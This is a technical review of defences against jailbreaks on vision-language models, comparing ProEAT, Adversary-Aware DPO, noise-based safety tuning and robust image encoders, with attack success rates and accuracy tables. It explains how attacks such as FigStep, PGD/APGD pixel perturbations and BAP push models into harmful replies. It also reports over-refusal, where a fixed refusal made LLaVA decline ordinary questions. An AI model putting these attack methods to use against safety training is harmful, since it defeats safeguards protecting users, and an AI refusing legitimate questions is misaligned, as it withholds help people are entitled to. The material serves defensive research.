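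If the average is 2.0 for ordinary answers and 0.5 for refusals, the weights are 2.0/2.5 = 0.8 and 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The averaging keeps the weights from changing suddenly. With β = 0.9, a batch of ordinary answers with a loss of 1.0 would lower their average from 2.0 to 1.9, and their weight would fall from 0.80 to about 0.79. ProEAT also sets upper and lower limits on the weights, so both tasks keep influencing training.

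The rule trains more on whichever task has the larger loss, but a larger loss does not always mean that the model is doing worse on that task. Ordinary answers can have many wordings, so even a good model keeps a sizeable loss on them, whereas the loss on a standard refusal can approach zero. Late in training, the rule will tend to favour ordinary answers for this reason alone. This may limit over-refusal, but the rule does not measure whether the model refuses reliably.

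Lu and colleagues give little evidence that the weighting helps. They trained Bunny for one epoch (one pass through the data) without updating the weighting and measured an accuracy of 52.3% and an average attack success rate of 6%. Their most accurate one-epoch run with the full method had an accuracy of 54.7% and a success rate of 7%. These differences are small, and the runs may have differed in the number of attack rounds. Leaving out the projector stage gave an accuracy of 53.3% and a success rate of 9%.

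The total loss has one more term, which compares the model with a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} = \lambda\left(W_{\text{clean}}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}) + W_{\text{adv}}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{ref}}_{\text{adv}})\right)$$

where λ is a fixed coefficient. Lu and colleagues intend this term to keep the model's behaviour consistent with the reference. As written, it would not do so if the reference model is frozen. The reference losses are then constants for any given batch, and constants have no gradient. If the weights also stay fixed during the update, the gradient of the whole loss is just (1 + λ) times the gradient without the reference term. With λ = 0.1, the gradient would be 10% larger and point in exactly the same direction. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel out even that difference, because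 they rescale gradients. The code may of course differ from the published formula.

### One refusal or many

The wording of the refusals used in training affected LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions. Lu and colleagues compared a single fixed refusal, which began "I'm sorry, but I can't", with varied refusals written by GPT-4. On LLaVA-Bench, a small set of ordinary questions about images, the undefended model scored 54.5%, the model trained on the fixed refusal 50.5%, and the model trained on varied refusals 57.7%. Training on the fixed refusal made the model over-defensive, so it gave the stock reply to legitimate questions.

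The model with the fixed refusal resisted some attacks better than the model with varied refusals. FigStep, which puts a harmful request into the image as written text, had a success rate of 0.00 against the first and 0.18 against the second. For attacks that wrap the request in a jailbreak template, the rates were 0.01 and 0.08. The paper's discussion attributes the 0.18 to the fixed refusal, but this is probably a mistake, since the table for this experiment lists it under varied refusals. The main results also report 0.18 for the model with varied refusals, which has 57.7% accuracy.

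A fixed refusal is easier to learn than varied ones because the model can predict every word of it. If ten wordings were equally likely, even a perfect model would have a loss of at least log 10, or about 2.3, since it could not predict which one the label would use. GPT-4's refusals may also mention the subject of the request. To predict such a refusal, the model has to use the question, which could make it less likely to refuse everything.

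The weighting rule did not prevent over-refusal. A fixed refusal should quickly lower the refusal loss and shift the weight towards ordinary answers, but the version with the fixed refusal was the one that lost accuracy.

The size of both effects is uncertain. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so the gap of 7.2 percentage points is about four questions. The 3.2-point gain over the undefended model is about two, too few to show that refusal training improves ordinary answers. FigStep's success rate also varies within the paper. In another comparison, a LLaVA trained with the same two attacks has the same 57.7% accuracy but a FigStep rate of 0.07. A developer can reasonably conclude that a single stock refusal risks over-refusal, but not that varied refusals necessarily let FigStep through.

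### Preferring a refusal to a harmful reply

ProEAT's refusal loss raises the probability of a refusal and lowers that of a harmful reply only indirectly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both texts. It uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the model under training with a frozen reference model. Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, put a perturbed image into this comparison. In their method, ADPO, the preferred reply $y_p$ is safe and the rejected reply $y_r$ is harmful. PGD perturbs the image to make the rejected reply likely, and the model then minimises

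$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{P_\theta(y_p \mid x+\delta^*, p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_p \mid x, p)} - \log \frac{P_\theta(y_r \mid x+\delta^*, p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x, p)}\right]\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts as an exact copy of the reference. Without a perturbation, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the perturbation lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 4 and raises that of the harmful reply by 6, the bracket becomes −10 and the loss rises to 1.31. The factor that scales the gradient also grows, from 0.50 to 0.73, because a pair has more influence on the update when the model ranks it wrongly.

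The reference model sees the clean image, while the model being trained sees the perturbed one. The loss falls below 0.69 only if the model being trained gives the refusal a higher relative probability under attack than the reference model does without an attack. The reference model's probabilities are inside σ, so they affect the size of each update, unlike ProEAT's reference term.

Weng and colleagues also trained the reference model adversarially before the DPO stage. It learned to refuse harmful requests on perturbed images and to answer ordinary questions on clean ones, much as in ProEAT's joint stage but without text suffixes. To test each change separately, they trained one version with only the robust reference model (AR-DPO) and another with only the perturbed images in the DPO loss (AT-DPO).

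The training set had only 200 harmful image-text pairs. Of these, 80 came from the multimodal part of HarmBench (a benchmark of harmful requests), 40 combined harmful text with blank images, and 80 used images made with typography or an image generator. The set also included 500 ordinary examples meant to preserve the model's usefulness.

The table below gives their results for LLaVA-1.5. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates in per cent. The last two are scores on ordinary questions, where higher is better. GPT-4 grades the answers in both MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. MM-Vet covers skills such as recognition, reading and mathematics.

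| Training | Separate jailbreak image for each request | One jailbreak image for all requests | Text jailbreaks shown with images | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 64.5 | 42.0 | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| Supervised safety tuning | 76.0 | 19.0 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 33.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| AR-DPO | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 47.7 |
| AT-DPO | 8.5 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 28.9 | 51.6 |
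| ADPO | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 | 48.2 |

Safety tuning without perturbations lowered the success rate of images optimised for each request only from 84.0% to 76.0%, while ADPO lowered it to 0.5%. Most of the improvement on LLaVA-1.5 came from the robust reference model, since AR-DPO, which uses that reference but runs DPO on clean images, differed from ADPO by only one successful attack in 200 requests on these images. DPO normally starts from a copy of its reference model, so AR-DPO probably inherited the reference's robustness.

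On the newer LLaVA-1.6, by contrast, ADPO did better than either of its parts, AR-DPO and AT-DPO, did alone. Images optimised for each request never succeeded after ADPO, but they succeeded 3.5% of the time after AT-DPO, 8.5% after AR-DPO and 7.0% after ordinary DPO.

The robust reference also reduced general performance. ADPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 29.9 to 24.2, whereas AT-DPO left it at 28.9, the same as ordinary DPO. A developer who needs a useful model might accept AT-DPO's weaker protection. Both the training set and the 200 requests used to test jailbreak images draw on HarmBench, so attack success rates could be higher on other kinds of requests.

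Weng and colleagues also tried perturbing the language model's internal activations instead of the pixels. This worked almost as well with a robust reference model, where images optimised for each request succeeded 2.0% of the time. Without one, the rate was 31.5%, hardly better than the 33.0% for ordinary DPO. They suggest that the model overfitted to patterns in the activations.

Plots of the language model's final internal representations of harmful and harmless requests show what changed with training. In the undefended LLaVA-1.5, jailbreak images moved harmful requests towards the harmless group. After ADPO, but not after supervised tuning, the attacked requests stayed closer to the harmful group. This fits the idea that ADPO stops the perturbation from making a harmful request look harmless to the model, but the evidence is only suggestive because the plots reduce thousands of dimensions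 to a few.

### Random noise in place of an attack

A developer could avoid the cost of the inner attack by adding random noise to the training images. The objective then contains an average over noise *n* where adversarial training has a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta; x+n, p, y)\right]$$

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, trained models to refuse harmful requests on perturbed images after finding that noise alone can weaken a VLM's safety training. They added Gaussian noise to the images with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 levels. They gave the models 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and counted an attack as successful if a classifier rated the reply as toxic. The noise raised the success rate on all three models, by 2.4 to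 9.3 percentage points.

The Robust-VLGuard training set has 4,467 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples. In half of the safety examples, the image is related to the harmful request. The others are text requests, half with an unrelated photograph and half with no image. The unrelated photographs prepare the model for attacks in which the image is unrelated to the request.

Each training image had a 70% chance of receiving noise, with a randomly chosen standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15. The ordinary examples also received noise, so the model could not learn to refuse just because an image was noisy. ProEAT's data allows that shortcut. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained only the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, using LoRA. For MiniGPT-4, they also trained the projector. Tuning took about three hours on one GPU.

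The table shows the percentage of replies that were toxic. The optimised images have a perturbation budget of 32/255, eight times the 4/255 used in the LLaVA recipes for correct answers.

| | Before tuning, clean → noisy | After tuning, clean → noisy | After tuning, optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 50.5 → 57.2 | 29.9 → 34.5 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.7 → 60.1 | 43.6 → 42.3 | 62.5 |
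| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 → 44.1 | 16.0 → 16.5 | 53.7 |

The tuned models gave fewer toxic replies on both clean and noisy images, and noise made less difference than before. Usefulness declined modestly. On clean images, the MM-Vet score fell from 59.9 to 56.2 for InternVL2 and from 33.0 to 30.3 for LLaVA-1.5, and barely changed for MiniGPT-4.

Tuning gave little protection against optimised images. It lowered MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic replies on images optimised with the same budget by less than six percentage points, from 59.4%, although it more than halved the rate on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same weakness in digit classifiers trained on random noise.

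Wang, Zuo and colleagues therefore added a cleaning step before the VLM. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, adds a little noise to the uploaded image and then reconstructs it. This breaks up the attacker's pattern but leaves some roughly Gaussian noise, which the tuned VLM can handle. With this step, the share of toxic replies to optimised images fell to 33.4% for InternVL2, 43.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and 13.6% for MiniGPT-4, close to the rates on clean images. The search for attack images did not include the cleaning step, and an attacker who knew about it could look for perturbations that survive it.

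## Which weights are trained, and why a robust image encoder comes first

Adversarial visual instruction tuning helps a VLM if its image encoder is already robust, but otherwise badly damages it. Wang and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder and got what they call a "completely crashed model". They gave no scores for it, but Malik and colleagues measured the damage in a similar experiment.

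### What happens with an ordinary encoder

Malik and colleagues also applied the Align+AT recipe with ordinary CLIP as the frozen encoder instead of the robust AdvXLCLIP-L. The table below shows results averaged over two captioning datasets (COCO and Flickr30k) and four question-answering datasets: VQAv2, TextVQA, VizWiz (photographs and questions from blind people) and OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge).

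| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | Ordinary tuning | Adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, clean images (CIDEr) | 100.3 | 54.8 |
| Captions, plain APGD at 4/255 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| Captions, APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 | 1.1 | below 1 |
| Questions, clean images (%) | 54.5 | 36.5 |
| Questions, plain APGD at 4/255 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| Questions, APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 | 0 | below 1 |

Adversarial tuning reduced the model's captioning score by almost half and its accuracy by a third on clean images. It also made the model less robust to plain APGD, even at the budget used in training. The model still made some use of the image, since it scored 77 CIDEr on clean COCO photographs. A model that ignored the image would give every photograph the same caption and score far lower.

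### Why later layers cannot repair the features

Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to fragile visual features. A simple argument shows why these are such a problem when the encoder is frozen. The projector and the language model learn about the image only through the encoder's features, φ(*x* + δ). Suppose an attacker can perturb a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat until their features are identical:

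$$\phi(x_{\text{dog}} + \delta_1) = \phi(x_{\text{cat}} + \delta_2)$$

Whatever weights the later layers have, they must now give the same answer to "What animal is this?" for both photographs. If the two are equally common, the lowest average loss the layers can reach is log 2, or about 0.69, by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. For *K* equally common photographs with different answers and the same features, the average loss is at least log *K*, which is about 4.6 for a hundred photographs. Training the later layers cannot lower this limit. It can only make them spread probability across the possible answers, which may also make their answers on clean images worse.

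The same problem arises when the photographs' features are close but not identical. The later layers can then tell the photographs apart only by reacting strongly to small differences, which makes these layers easier to attack. A robust encoder keeps the features of the perturbed dog close to those of the clean dog, so the later layers have reliable features to learn from.

Measurements by Malik and colleagues support this account. They compared the features of clean and attacked images after the projector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The average was 0.53 for undefended LLaVA and about 0.95 for Align+AT. The projector in Align+AT was also trained on perturbed images, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference.

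They then added random noise to the attacked images before showing them to the undefended model. The similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and the model's captions and answers recovered to about the level of the robust models, although none of its weights had changed. The attacked images therefore still contained the information needed to answer, but the encoder had not passed it on. The improvement does not hold against an attacker who can fully adapt to the noise, so noise is not a secure defence.

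Images built to attack one encoder also did little harm to models with a different one. Malik and colleagues made several versions of LLaVA, starting from the same language model and giving each version a different encoder. COCO images optimised against the CLIP version, with a perturbation size of 8/255, lowered that version's CIDEr score to 2.0. On the same images, the FARE version scored 114.1 and a version with another robust encoder, AdvXL-H, scored 108.4, both close to their clean scores.

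This is partly because robust encoders are hard to attack, but the reverse test gave a similar result. Images optimised against the AdvXL-H version lowered its score to 44.1, but the fragile CLIP version still scored 111.8 on them. Sharing a language model therefore helped the attacker little, whereas images made to attack OpenFlamingo had worked well on LLaVA, which shares only OpenFlamingo's encoder. The test is imperfect because fine-tuning had changed the language model differently in each version.

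Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA two image encoders, CLIP and the robust AdvXL-G. Under plain APGD at 4/255, the model scored 93.2 on COCO with AdvXL-G alone, 12.4 with CLIP alone and only 18.1 with both. CLIP's fragile features still degraded the output when reliable ones were available. However, the model had been trained only on clean images, on which CLIP is the better encoder, so nothing in its training favoured AdvXL-G. The result shows that one fragile encoder is enough to break an ordinarily tuned model, but adversarial tuning might still train later layers to disregard that encoder.

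The argument about identical features also applies less directly to the crash that Wang and colleagues saw, because their recipe lets the encoder learn. In principle, the encoder could have become more robust during tuning, as ordinary CLIP does with FARE. The language model may have adapted to the corrupted features faster than the slowly learning encoder could improve them, but this is a guess. SafeMed-R1, the medical model that gained robustness starting from standard Qwen models, is an apparent exception to the rule that a robust encoder must come first.

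### How much each part contributes

Malik and colleagues tested each stage of the defence with APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, twice the budget used in tuning. The averages cover the same six datasets as before.

| LLaVA with | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 1.1 | 0 |
| FARE | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Robustly pre-trained encoder (Align) | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| The same encoder and end-to-end adversarial tuning (Align+AT) | 43.5 | 30.2 |

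The robustly pre-trained encoder provides about 96% of the total improvement in captioning and 86% in question answering. Wang and colleagues found similar shares at 8/255, where their encoder accounts for about 95% of Δ²LLaVA⁴'s improvement averaged over their two captioning datasets and 93% averaged over their two question-answering datasets. Their encoder is larger than the CLIP it replaced, which may explain some of its advantage, but AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP.

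These percentages apply only when the developer adds the robust encoder first. Without that encoder, adversarial tuning makes the model worse, so the two contributions are not independent.

End-to-end tuning helped most with visual question answering. It raised accuracy under attack by about five percentage points on VQAv2, VizWiz and OKVQA, but by only 1.9 on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image. Captioning scores rose by 3.0 points on COCO and 0.8 on Flickr30k.

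FARE's lower scores may come partly from its training data, not only from the requirement to match CLIP's features. FARE was trained on ImageNet, while AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on a far larger collection of images and captions.

The type of training data matters too. AdvXL-H is AdvXLCLIP-H, the larger version of AdvXLCLIP-L, trained further on perturbed ImageNet photographs with category labels. This extra training lowered LLaVA's COCO score under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 from 57.2 to 43.9, and its accuracy on clean TextVQA questions from 42.3% to 21.0%. Training with a category label such as "bus" does not reward the encoder for preserving the words on the side of the bus, whereas a caption may mention them.

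With a ViT-B/16 encoder trained on perturbed ImageNet photographs from the start, LLaVA did even worse on both tasks than with FARE, averaging 7.3 CIDEr on captions and 10.1% on questions under the same attack. ViT-B/16 is also a smaller network, so its training data may not be the only reason.

Malik and colleagues propose a cheap way to screen encoders before building a whole VLM. The developer fits a single matrix *W* that maps the candidate encoder's features $\phi_r(x)$ to CLIP's features $\phi_c(x)$, by minimising

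$$1 - \cos\left(\phi_c(x),\ W\phi_r(x)\right)$$

Comparing the mapped features with CLIP's text features for category names turns the encoder into a classifier. If it still classifies well under a weak attack (ten rounds of PGD at 1/255), it should suit a VLM. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well on this test and later in LLaVA, while ViT-B/16 did poorly on both. Three encoders are a small sample for judging how well the test predicts success, and a classification test may miss abilities such as reading.

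### Whether to freeze the encoder

Once the encoder is robust, a developer can either freeze it during adversarial tuning or keep training it. Malik and colleagues tried both, and the table gives the average captioning scores for each.

| Attack | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain APGD, 4/255 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| Plain APGD, 8/255 | 65.3 | 59.3 |
| APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 | 43.5 | 35.1 |

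Training the encoder made little difference at the perturbation budget used in tuning, but it considerably reduced robustness to larger perturbations and stronger attacks. At 8/255 under APGD-Ensemble, it more than cancelled the benefit of adversarial tuning, leaving the score below the 41.6 that Align reached without such tuning. Malik and colleagues conclude that tuning should preserve the features the encoder learned in pre-training. The encoder seems to have adapted to the three-step attack at 4/255 and lost some of its more general robustness. The extra ImageNet training of AdvXL-H had a similar effect.

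Wang and colleagues did train the encoder, at one twentieth of the base learning rate, and their model still improved. Against perturbations of 8/255, its COCO score rose from 76.4 with ordinary tuning to 79.8 with adversarial tuning at 4/255, and its VQAv2 accuracy rose from 41.1% to 43.9%. This conflicts less directly with the other result than it seems to, because they compared adversarial tuning with ordinary tuning rather than a trained encoder with a frozen one. Freezing their encoder might therefore have given a larger gain.

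The low learning rate may also have protected their encoder by keeping its weights close to their pre-trained values. An experiment that varied only this rate would help show whether it did. Until then, freezing the encoder is the safer choice, because the only direct comparison favours it.

The stage at which adversarial training begins matters less. Malik and colleagues compared attacking images only in LLaVA's second training stage, visual instruction tuning, with attacking them in both stages. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, attacking both stages instead of one lowered the average captioning score from 43.5 to 42.0 and raised question-answering accuracy from 30.2% to 30.7%. The accuracy gain is within the sampling error of roughly one point for 2,000 questions, and attacking images in both stages takes more computation.

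The difference may be small partly because the second stage trains the projector again on perturbed images, regardless of how the first stage trained it. With ordinary CLIP, using two adversarial stages raised the clean captioning score from 54.8 to 60.8 but left almost no robustness to APGD-Ensemble.

### Training only the encoder, with help from language

Methods that train the encoder directly can start from ordinary CLIP, because they change the features themselves. Recent ones try to improve on FARE by adding guidance from language.

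Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, calculate the training loss through a whole VLM but update only its image encoder. (AdPO is unrelated to ADPO, the refusal method described earlier.) To save compute, they use a small VLM that joins CLIP to a language model with 450 million parameters. They then move the trained encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of that model.

For each ImageNet photograph, PGD finds a perturbation of up to 2/255 that moves the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the clean image, as in FARE. The small VLM then describes both the clean and the perturbed image. Its description of the clean image becomes the preferred reply $y_p$, and its description of the perturbed one becomes the rejected reply $y_r$. No human captions are needed. One part of the loss is a version of DPO:

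$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_p \mid x, p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_p \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_r \mid x+\delta^*, p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x+\delta^*, p)}\right)$$

This rewards the correct description only on the clean image. On the perturbed image, it discourages the wrong description without teaching the right one. Liu and colleagues therefore add another loss:

$$-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(P_t)\, \log P_t, \qquad P_t = P_\theta(y_{p,t} \mid y_{p,<t},\ x+\delta^*,\ p)$$

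The operator sg treats its argument as a constant, so each token's usual loss is multiplied by the probability the model already gives that token. In the earlier example of a dog on a sofa, the attack left the correct words "A", "brown" and "dog" with probabilities of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05. Ordinary training would push these probabilities up with strengths of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.95. AdPO's weighting changes the strengths to 0.16, 0.21 and about 0.05, so the word the attack damaged most now gets the weakest push. Liu and colleagues accept this because they expect ordinary supervised training to overfit and harm the model's performance on other data.

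DAFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, trains the encoder without the language model, using human captions as guidance. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results under attack at 4/255 with each method's encoder, alongside its results with the version of FARE that the same team trained.

| | FARE → AdPO | FARE → DAFT |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 31.0 → 47.6 | 45.2 → 48.1 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 17.5 → 27.9 | 16.1 → 17.3 |
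| VQAv2 (%) | 23.0 → 37.6 | 33.0 → 34.5 |
| TextVQA (%) | 9.1 → 17.6 | 9.4 → 8.7 |

AdPO's gains over FARE are much larger than DAFT's, but the baselines differ. The AdPO team trained both of its encoders on ImageNet at 2/255, while the DAFT team trained both of its own on COCO at 4/255. The two new methods score almost the same on COCO, although DAFT may benefit from having trained on that dataset.

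The DAFT experiments also tested its two losses separately. Against perturbations of 2/255, the average captioning score was 39.2 when the encoder learned only to match the original CLIP's features, 30.1 when it learned only from captions, and 41.5 with both. Most of DAFT's robustness therefore comes from feature matching, which FARE also uses, and captions add a little. Replacing the captions with category names, while keeping the feature matching, lowered the score to 26.3. Category names also hurt AdvXL-H.

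Neither AdPO nor DAFT comes close to the robustness of a robustly pre-trained encoder. LLaVA with ΔCLIP and ordinary tuning scored 100.1 on COCO at 4/255, about twice its score with AdPO or DAFT. The scores come from different papers, but differences in sampling are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Malik and colleagues also tested AdPO and found that it beat FARE, but that both remained weak under APGD-Ensemble. AdPO and DAFT are still useful to a developer who must keep an existing VLM and can replace only its encoder. An encoder trained with either method might also be robust enough to make end-to-end tuning work, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

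### Why ProEAT works with ordinary encoders

Lu and colleagues report success with ProEAT on three VLMs with ordinary encoders. They also claim that adversarially training the projector is more effective than adversarially training the encoder. Both findings at first seem to conflict with the crashes described above.

The claim about the projector rests on a test with LLaVA. Training only the projector lowered the success rate of FigStep, the attack that writes a harmful request into the image, from 0.36 to 0.04, while a FARE encoder lowered it to 0.34. For images related to the harmful request, the trained projector lowered the rate from 0.32 to 0.16, and FARE lowered it to 0.25.

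These tests are weak evidence about robustness to perturbed pixels. FigStep shows the model plainly legible text, not a photograph with a small perturbation, and a good encoder should read that text correctly. FARE was designed to keep features stable under small pixel changes, so there is no reason to expect it to stop FigStep. It is unclear why the projector did so much better. It may have learned to suppress details that the model needs for reading, but FARE also impairs reading and barely affected the attack.

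The advantage over encoder training also does not hold across models. The table gives the success rates for FigStep first, then for images related to the request. The last row shows the full ProEAT method, which also trains the language model to refuse.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Bunny | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.32 / 0.31 |
| Encoder training | 0.34 / 0.25 | 0.38 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
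| Full ProEAT | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 |

Training only the encoder protected mPLUG-Owl2 against FigStep better than the full ProEAT method did, and training only the projector protected LLaVA better than the full method did. These results do not support a general rule that the projector matters more.

ProEAT's feature-matching stage probably does not explain why refusal training did not crash. A projector can suppress the features that an attack disturbs, but it cannot restore information that the encoder has lost. When Lu and colleagues left this stage out of Bunny's training, FigStep's success rate was 0.32, compared with 0.23 in the most accurate run that included it. But the average success rate over all five attacks barely changed and stayed far below the undefended model's 0.27, so most of the protection remained without feature matching.

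The refusal target is a better explanation. In correct-answer training, identical features are a problem because the dog and the cat need different answers. In refusal training, the right reply to a request for help making a weapon is a refusal whatever the photograph shows, so all *K* images have the same label and the lower limit of log *K* on the loss disappears. The model can also learn to refuse from the text alone, which the pixel attack cannot change.

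The choice of tests cannot be the whole explanation, because refusal training also works against real pixel attacks. Lu and colleagues report that BAP, an attack that optimises both the image and the text, succeeded 68% of the time against the original LLaVA and 2% of the time after training. ADPO, which also starts from an ordinary LLaVA-1.5, stopped nearly all the images optimised for each request.

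A model that learns to refuse harmful requests accompanied by attacked images may still describe those images incorrectly. For example, a LLaVA trained with ProEAT might refuse to give instructions for a weapon when shown an attacked photograph of a train, yet still caption the train as a bus. The accuracy that Lu and colleagues report would not show this error, because they measured it on ordinary questions about clean images.

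## Choosing the perturbation budget and attack steps for training

Adversarial tuning needs two settings that ordinary tuning does not: the perturbation budget and the number of PGD steps. Published recipes differ on both.

| Training run | Budget | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| Align+AT | 4/255 | 3 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 4/255 | 3 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 8/255 | 5 |
| ProEAT | 8/255 | probably 10 |
| FARE (encoder only) | 4/255 | 10 |

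The entry for ProEAT is uncertain because Lu and colleagues report a PGD "step size of 10" for it. They probably mean ten steps, since one step of ten levels would exceed a budget of eight.

The perturbation budget and the number of attack steps depend on each other. To reach the edge of a 4/255 budget in three steps, a pixel value must move at least 1.3 levels per step. At 8/255 it must move 2.7 levels, or 1.6 if the attack has five steps. Steps smaller than this leave part of the budget unused, but the gradient can change partway through a large step. Developers who raise the budget therefore tend to add steps too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

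### What a larger budget demands

Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so the worst-case loss can only grow with the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y) \ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y)$$

A model with a low worst-case loss at 8/255 is thus at least as safe at 4/255. This seems to favour training at the largest practical budget, though training may not achieve a low loss at 8/255.

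Suppose a photograph shows a sign with grey letters at level 130 on a background at level 120. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can darken the letters to 126 and lighten the background to 124, which leaves a contrast of two levels. With 8/255, the attacker can move both to 125, which erases the letters so that no model can read them. Training at 8/255 therefore teaches the model to rely less on such faint details, and it may ignore them in clean or weakly attacked images, where they are still legible.

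In general, an attacker can erase any detail with a contrast of up to twice the budget, which is 8 levels at 4/255, 16 at 8/255 and 32 at 16/255.

Wang and colleagues pre-trained ΔCLIP in stages, using larger images and more PGD steps at each successive stage and doubling the perturbation budget in the last. About 89% of the training samples came in the first stage, where an image has only 64 patches and attacks take little compute. Only 2% came in the last stage, where the attacker could change nine times as many pixel values as in the first.

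The schedule lets the encoder learn most of its visual representations before it trains on the strongest attacks. No experiment compares it with a constant budget, so it is unknown whether the late increase helped. Because of that increase, ΔCLIP had already trained at 8/255 before instruction tuning began, so even the model tuned at 4/255 started with some training on larger perturbations.

### Δ²LLaVA at 4/255 and 8/255

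The table below compares a model with ordinary tuning to the two versions of Δ²LLaVA. All three use ΔCLIP. The captioning scores are CIDEr and the question-answering scores are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary tuning | Tuned at 4/255 | Tuned at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack at 4/255** | | | |
| COCO | 100.1 | 104.4 | 95.4 |
| Flickr30k | 62.2 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| VQAv2 | 59.6 | 64.9 | 61.0 |
| TextVQA | 29.8 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
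| **Attack at 8/255** | | | |
| COCO | 76.4 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| Flickr30k | 44.6 | 47.2 | 45.0 |
| VQAv2 | 41.1 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| TextVQA | 17.7 | 19.4 | 22.5 |

Under the weaker attack, at 4/255, the model tuned at 8/255 scored 4.7 points lower on COCO captioning than the ordinarily tuned model, which had no adversarial tuning. It scored 9.0 points lower than the model tuned at 4/255, but it was already 8.0 points behind that model on clean images. Most of the 9.0-point gap therefore reflects worse captioning even without an attack, and the model tuned at 8/255 is not much easier to attack at 4/255 than the model tuned at 4/255.

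The larger training budget improved question answering against the stronger attack but hardly helped captioning. VQAv2 accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher than for the model tuned at 4/255, a difference probably too large to be explained by sampling error with 500 questions. Captioning scores rose by 1.5 points on COCO and fell by 2.2 on Flickr30k.

Short answers may benefit more because they are easier to guess. A model that can no longer make out the relevant detail can still choose the most likely answer to the question, and for a yes/no question it will often be right. A caption guessed this way would score poorly. This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiment did not separate guesses from answers based on the image.

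Caption scores followed a similar pattern under targeted attacks. When Wang and colleagues attacked at 4/255, the model tuned at 4/255 averaged 113.3 CIDEr and the model tuned at 8/255 averaged 107.8. When they attacked at 8/255, the model tuned at 8/255 scored higher, averaging 94.5 against 91.3. The ordinarily tuned model had the highest average under the 8/255 attack, at 103.5, but it produced the attacker's text once in 60 attempts, while the other two never did. The samples are too small to establish any of these differences.

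The 8/255 version also used five attack steps instead of three, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget. The encoder was trained during tuning, so the larger perturbations may have changed features that a frozen encoder would have kept. A developer who expects perturbations of about 4/255 has little reason to train at 8/255. If larger perturbations are expected, the choice depends on whether the model will mainly answer questions or write captions.

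Malik and colleagues found a smaller gain from tuning at 4/255 when the attacks were weaker. On VQAv2 under APGD-Ensemble, the gain was 2.6 percentage points against attacks at 2/255, half the gain against attacks at 8/255. They did not tune a model at 8/255, so there is no second test of the larger training budget.

### ProEAT at three budgets

Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and concluded that 8/255 was the best compromise. The columns headed "success" give attack success rates.

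| Training budget | FigStep success | Success of images related to the request | Accuracy on ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 52.9 |
| 8/255 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 57.7 |
| 16/255 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 52.4 |

Neither test uses perturbed pixels, so the results cannot show which training budget protects best against pixel attacks, though they may indicate how readily the model refuses.

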